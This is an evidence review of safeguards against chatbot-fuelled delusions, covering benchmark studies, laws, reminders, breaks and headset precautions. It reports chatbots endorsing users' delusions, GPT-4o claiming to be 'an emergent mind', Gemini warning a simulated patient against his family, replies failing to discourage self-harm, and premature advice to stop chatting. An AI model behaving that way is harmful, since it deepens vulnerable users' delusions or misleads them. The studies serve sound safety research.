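Users' own descriptions are better evidence of what they believe than their role-play. Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users to describe their relationships with chatbots. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots a year later, about 42% described a supportive companion and 40% a tool, assistant or system, while under 4% described a romantic partner. The number of people whose descriptions involved companionship rose from 173 to 217 over the year. Some users may therefore have started with a game or a practical task and ended up with something closer to a friendship,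 though the change doesn't show that they came to think the character was conscious.

Users who know that a character is invented may still be misled by what it says. Character.AI's characters include therapists and mentors. A user may understand that a therapist character is fictional and still follow its advice to stop speaking to his brother. He would be mistaken about his brother, and asking him whether the therapist is conscious would not reveal that.

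## Which safeguards the evidence supports

Researchers have tested changes to chatbots' replies more thoroughly than any other safeguard, though nearly always with simulated users or old conversations. Lawmakers have mostly required notices and labels, but there is less evidence that these work. For example, a user may know that a therapist character is fictional and still follow its advice to stop speaking to his brother. A notice that the character is fictional would do little for him, and better advice would help more.

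### How chatbots answer a single message

Clinicians who treat psychosis try to acknowledge a patient's distress without agreeing with the delusion. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) call this "non-collusive empathy" in *Lost in Delusion*. If a woman says that her neighbours have hidden cameras in her lamps, a clinician might say that this must be frightening and ask how she has been sleeping. Developers can train a chatbot to respond similarly and to suggest someone who can help.

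In August 2025, ChatGPT often failed to do this. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) wrote 79 messages containing signs of psychosis and 79 ordinary messages of similar length and style. They sent each message once to each of three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians who did not know which version had replied rated how appropriate all 474 answers were.

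| Version | Odds of a worse rating for a psychotic message, compared with an ordinary one |
|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT | 43 times as high |
| GPT-4o | 14 times as high |
| Paid GPT-5 | 9 times as high |

These figures come from analysing each version separately. A combined analysis put the free version's ratio at 26, the figure in the headline of Dolan's news report, *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (2026). That ratio compares the free version's responses to psychotic messages with its responses to ordinary ones, although the headline is easy to misread as comparing the free and paid versions. The paid version's ratio was about a third as large.

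An odds ratio also exaggerates the difference in probability. Suppose 5% of ordinary messages get a poor reply, which is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 26 gives 26 to 19, or a probability of 58%. Psychotic messages would then get a poor reply about 12 times as often as ordinary ones, which is still alarming.

Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the test may underestimate the problem because it used single messages, while many reported cases involved very long conversations.

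### Why short tests can miss failures

A long exchange about a delusion gives a model a pattern to continue. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant. The team gave this conversation to five other models as though each had written the chatbot's side. They then sent test messages, such as one in which Lee proposes to stop his psychiatric medication. They sent most of these three times: with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116.

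People with training in psychology rated the replies from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as referring Lee to somebody who could help.

| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

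GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 2.12 after 116 turns, a change its average doesn't show. It also went from denying that it had emotions or consciousness to calling itself "an emergent mind". Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became more protective as the history grew, perhaps because a long record of strange beliefs contains more evidence that something is wrong. Testing only without history would therefore have underestimated both GPT-4o's risk and how protective the two best models could be.

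When Lee asked for a letter to his family about the simulation, GPT-5.2 refused to present the simulation as true but offered to help him write that his thoughts had become frightening and that he could not cope alone. Gemini 3 Pro warned him that his relatives might try to medicate him or lock him up, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*.

The differences between the models are large, but they come from one invented patient and a single reply to each message. Another patient's history might produce a different ranking.

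### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replaced the invented patient with logs from 18 real users who had reported delusions and psychological harm. The team took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from these logs. After each user message, a newer model wrote a reply and GPT-5.1 judged it. The conversation then continued from the original transcript, so the new replies never affected what the user wrote next.

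| Who wrote the replies | Delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion |
|---|---|
| The original chatbots | 86% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% |
| GPT-4o, answering again | 50% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% |

Comparing the models with the original chatbots overstates progress. Every model did better, but the team had picked these excerpts because the original replies were bad, so almost any second attempt would look like an improvement. Even GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, scored far better when it answered the same messages again. A fairer measure of progress is the drop from 50% for GPT-4o's second attempt to 16% for GPT-5.4.

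Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse on this measure than the older GPT-4 Turbo. A model that rarely shows delusional behaviour can also fail to discourage harm. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, showed delusional behaviour in about 13% of its replies, but it discouraged harm in 5% of the replies that the team judged for this, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4.

Replies got worse when the team added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts. The share that failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%. GPT-5.4 also showed more delusional behaviour with longer histories, whereas GPT-5.2 became safer in the New York test. The two tests used different models, but they also used different kinds of history. Lee's story escalates steadily towards a crisis, while in a real log the warning signs may be scattered among hundreds of messages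 about other things. A developer who tested only with Lee's story might wrongly conclude that long conversations are no longer a problem.

### The app and the programming interface

Researchers usually access a model through its API, an interface for software developers. The public uses an app, where the company may add its own instructions and filters. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit published in April 2026, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues compared the two. They used 14 opening messages about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur, and a language model played the user for 20 turns. For the app, research assistants copied every message into ChatGPT by hand. Testing each opening message on two models, through both the API and the app, produced 56 conversations.

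In the app, GPT-4o scored three times as high for harmful behaviour as GPT-5. Through the API, GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high as it did in the app, while GPT-5 scored slightly lower. An API test can therefore overstate or understate the harmful behaviour users see.

In the app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall. GPT-4o's suggestions peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. The later suggestions are probably more useful, because by then the simulated user was more deeply involved.

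GPT-5 still had an average sycophancy score of nearly 1 per turn. Kirgis and colleagues interpret this as almost one sycophantic behaviour in every reply. However, the score also reflects how strong the sycophancy is, on a scale from 1 to 3, so one very sycophantic reply in every three would give the same average.

They also found that GPT-5 had changed while keeping the same name. Through the API in August 2025, it showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. In early October the proportions had reversed. An update may explain this. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes one on 3 October that cut replies falling short of the company's standards by 65–80%. We can't tell from that percentage how many of these replies remained.

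### Which changes to replies work

To learn why models fail and what would fix them, Aquilina and colleagues simulated 4,200 conversations between six models and users whose distress grew until they talked of harming themselves or others. Each simulated user had two versions, one with a delusion and one without.

With delusional users, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 supported the delusion in fewer than 5% of replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller models in 53–61%. The weaker models could recognise distress when asked, but often failed to act on it. During the most dangerous stage, one of them, OLMo-3-7B, suggested outside help in 66% of conversations without a delusion but only 22% of those with one.

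The researchers then tried several fixes on the four weaker models. Having a model assess the user's distress before replying did not reduce its support for delusions, and having it summarise the conversation seemed to make things worse. The only fix that clearly helped was having the model check for delusional beliefs and then write itself advice on how to respond. This agrees with the earlier simulation in which Shimgekar and colleagues gave the chatbot a score for signs of delusion.

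The fix depends on detecting delusional messages, which the weaker models did badly. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the messages that contained no delusion. Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms, because delusions are rare. If 1 conversation in 1,300 needs intervention, as in Anthropic's estimate for severe reality distortion potential, a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of the others would raise about 13 false alarms for every real case. A false alarm would annoy, for example, a novelist who asked for help with a paranoid character and was advised to see a doctor.

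### Newer models and what remains untested

These independent tests stop at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the evidence on later models comes from the companies that make them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports on long conversations with simulated users designed to provoke bad replies:

| Replies that complied with OpenAI's policies | June 2026 model | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
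| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

OpenAI considers only the decline on self-harm statistically significant, and says that undesirable replies did not become more common in its online experiments. The percentages are per reply, so the risk of at least one failure is higher over a long conversation. If each reply had an independent 98.1% chance of complying, 62% of conversations with 50 replies would contain at least one that did not. The actual share is probably lower, because failures are likely to cluster in fewer conversations and OpenAI chose difficult cases. The scores also combine delusions with other mental health problems.

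OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports large gains in conversations where a user's intention to harm themselves or others emerges gradually. It also describes a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. That safeguard could matter for delusions that grow over several days, which neither Kirgis's audit nor DelusionEval could test.

In 2025 Anthropic had newer Claude models continue conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. More recently, Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5 about the same as Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing.

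Together, the tests show that developers can greatly reduce chatbots' support for delusions, but none measured what a person believed, so they don't show that users benefit. The closest evidence from real people is mixed. Disagreeable chatbots made people's political attitudes less extreme in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, but a neutral chatbot did no better than a sycophantic one in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues.

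Safer replies may also drive users away. In another of Ibrahim's studies, over half of the people most wanted to continue with the sycophantic chatbot, and someone with a delusion can easily open a different app. Nicholls told 404 Media that companies have reasons to build chatbots that encourage intimacy and keep people engaged, which could increase the risk of delusions.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

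Reminders that a chatbot isn't human are meant to interrupt the feeling that somebody is there. They could help a user who has begun to think that a chatbot is conscious, but most users already know that they are talking to software. *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, 2026) argues that reminders may hurt isolated people. Someone who feels that only a chatbot supports them may feel even more alone when reminded that it isn't a person. Some people also confide in chatbots because chatbots aren't human and won't judge them.

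Their article makes an argument but reports no trial, and the harm they describe may be rare. But the benefit of the notices is equally uncertain. In logs like those of the 19 harmed users, a notice every few hours would have to counter hundreds of replies like GPT-4o's claim to be "an emergent mind". Training the chatbot not to make such claims seems more promising and would not interrupt users.

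The usual reminder that a chatbot is software may also address the wrong mistake. A man who believes he has made a great mathematical discovery needs to know that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which the reminder doesn't tell him. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, warning users about sycophancy made spirals much rarer but did not eliminate them.

Researchers could settle much of this with an ordinary randomized trial. They could show users of AI companions no notice, a notice that the companion is AI, or a notice that it tends to agree with them, then measure loneliness as well as belief. They would report the results for isolated users separately.

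### Breaks and time limits

Breaks could help by giving people time to sleep, talk to someone else or reconsider an idea. Sleep may matter most, because losing sleep can trigger mania and contribute to psychosis. If so, a limit on chatting after midnight might help more than a break every few hours during the day.

A chatbot can also tell a user to stop using it. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, labelled as one a day, from a simulated man who slowly becomes psychotic. The three Claude 4.5 models told him to step away from the chatbot on 23 to 28 of the 30 days. The two GPT-5.1 models eventually treated his messages as signs of illness but never gave this advice. Four other models, including DeepSeek-V3 and both versions of Gemini 2.5, never consistently treated the messages that way.

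Advice to stop can come too early. The researchers consider it premature that Claude Haiku 4.5 told the man to stop on the third day, when he had described only mild oddities. A real user might have been offended and left. The simulated man kept writing whatever the models replied, so the test can't show whether anyone would take the advice.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to take breaks during long use. Its published scores for teenagers measure the quality of replies, not whether anyone takes a break or benefits from one. The trial by Fang and colleagues also provides little support for time limits, because participants chose how long to talk.

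A strict limit could leave someone in crisis without the only confidant they have at two in the morning. A gentle prompt avoids that risk but is easy to ignore, particularly in a companion app that makes users feel guilty about leaving. To test whether limits work, researchers could offer heavy users free credit for their choice of several apps in return for accepting a randomly assigned nightly cut-off, then track their sleep and beliefs.

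### Labels and provenance marks

A viewer can see from a label that AI made or altered a picture. A provenance mark, such as the invisible watermark in Genie 4's output, lets software identify where a file came from. The mark protects a viewer only if an app reads it and displays the result, and people can make fakes with tools that add no mark.

Labeling headlines as "AI-generated" makes people rate them as less accurate, whether they are true or false. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found this in a study of nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling headlines "false". This makes sense because "AI-generated" describes how a headline was made, not whether it is true.

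A viewer can also believe a label and still be influenced by the fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake of somebody confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Most relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, even after an explicit warning, including people who said they believed the warning. Some may have assumed the researchers wanted them to use the video. But the result fits the experiment on edited photographs, where the label "AI-enhanced image" did not fully protect people's memories.

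A label might work better if it names the altered detail. Someone who reads "AI added the vehicle on the left" knows which detail to disregard, while "AI-enhanced" could refer to the colours. Checking the content may help too. In the experiment by Spearing and colleagues, looking for errors largely protected the people who read the AI-generated police report.

If only some fakes are labelled, people who get used to seeing labels may take an unlabelled fake for a genuine picture. Labels also can't expose real footage with a false caption, the only format that Hameleers and van der Meer found more credible than text.

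### Precautions for headsets

Designers could visibly mark virtual objects, for example with a coloured outline. Petiot and colleagues propose such cues to prevent memory confusion. The evidence is indirect but encouraging, because people made the most source errors when real and virtual shapes looked alike. An outline on a chair might also have warned some of the people who sat down without checking.

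Such signs could weaken the feeling of presence that users want. The effect may be small, since patients being treated for fear of heights accepted a whale swimming between the buildings. A designer could also mark only the objects that matter most, such as virtual furniture with no solid counterpart, or the exits and fire extinguishers in a copy of a real building.

Shorter sessions are a sensible precaution against derealization, but researchers have not established a safe length. The survey by Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann can't show whether long sessions cause symptoms, and the experiments all used short sessions. Researchers could assign people to sessions of 20 minutes, one hour or two hours, then ask about symptoms that evening and the next day.

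The evidence is somewhat stronger for giving users time to readjust. In the lucid-dreaming study, feelings of detachment typically faded within an hour or two. Waiting an hour or so before driving is therefore easy and covers much of the period when people feel detached, though nobody has tested whether it prevents accidents.

Screening would ask people about psychosis or persistent derealization before they use a headset. The Skyrim trial excluded people with psychiatric disorders, so it can't show how much screening would help them. A broad questionnaire would exclude too many people. The one Buck and Maheux used placed more than a quarter of young adult AI users at elevated risk of psychosis. Screening could also keep patients from VR treatments that might help them. A clinician could use the answers to decide who needs a shorter first session and someone in the room, rather than to exclude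 people.

### Clinicians asking about chatbots

A doctor needs to know that a patient uses a chatbot before considering its role in an illness, and many patients won't mention using one. The Vanderbilt team, in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, concludes that routine questions about AI use appear warranted. Shen's team gives the same advice, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026).

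Aquilina and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask how a chatbot has responded to a patient's unusual beliefs. Asking only whether the patient uses ChatGPT would mostly identify people who use it for everyday tasks. If the patient is willing to show the conversation, it could also help the clinician see whether the belief came before the chatbot's replies.

The questions take a few minutes and would improve the records that estimates like Vanderbilt's depend on. A clinician could still blame the chatbot too quickly and overlook a drug or an infection. We also don't know whether asking the questions helps patients recover. A hospital system could find out by introducing them in some clinics before others and comparing relapse rates.

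### What the laws require

New York's AI companion law, in effect since November 2025, requires companies to tell users, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice only if a reasonable person could mistake the companion for a human. It also requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the companion is AI and that they should take a break. Both laws require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

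No trial has tested the three-hour interval. A teenager who talks to a companion for two hours every night would never get a reminder, while an adult in New York who talks all day would get several. New York's rule also covers the isolated adults Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about.

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. People who publish deepfakes must disclose them, with lighter rules for art and satire. Under a deal EU legislators reached in May 2026, providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. These rules help people find out where content came from, but the deepfake experiments suggest that many viewers will still be influenced by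 what they see.

None of these provisions requires a company to test how its chatbot responds to a delusion in a long conversation, although this is the safeguard the evidence best supports. Moore and colleagues note that 42 US states have demanded that AI companies guard against sycophancy and "delusional outputs". A rule based on the research would require companies to test long conversations in the app people actually use, and to repeat the tests after each major update.

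### The safeguards side by side

| Safeguard | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that don't endorse delusions | Large differences between models in simulations and replayed logs | No test of whether people with delusions improve |
| Reminders that a chatbot is not human | Arguments for and against | No trial, especially with isolated users |
| Breaks and time limits | Links between long use and loneliness; some models advise simulated users to stop | No trial that assigns limits to heavy users |
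| Labels on AI-made media | Experiments in which labels lower belief in both true and false headlines | Viewers can believe a label and still rely on the fake |
| Provenance marks | Software can identify marked files | Unmarked fakes, and apps that don't show the marks |
| Visible signs of virtuality | More source errors when real and virtual objects look alike | No direct test of the signs |
| Shorter headset sessions | More symptoms among users with longer sessions | No comparison of assigned session lengths |
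| Time to readjust after a headset | Symptoms usually fade within hours or by the next day | No test of whether waiting prevents accidents |
| Screening headset users | Small, supervised studies of patients | Little evidence on who reacts badly at home |
| Clinicians asking about chatbots | Hospital records that probably miss many cases | No evidence yet on recovery or relapse |
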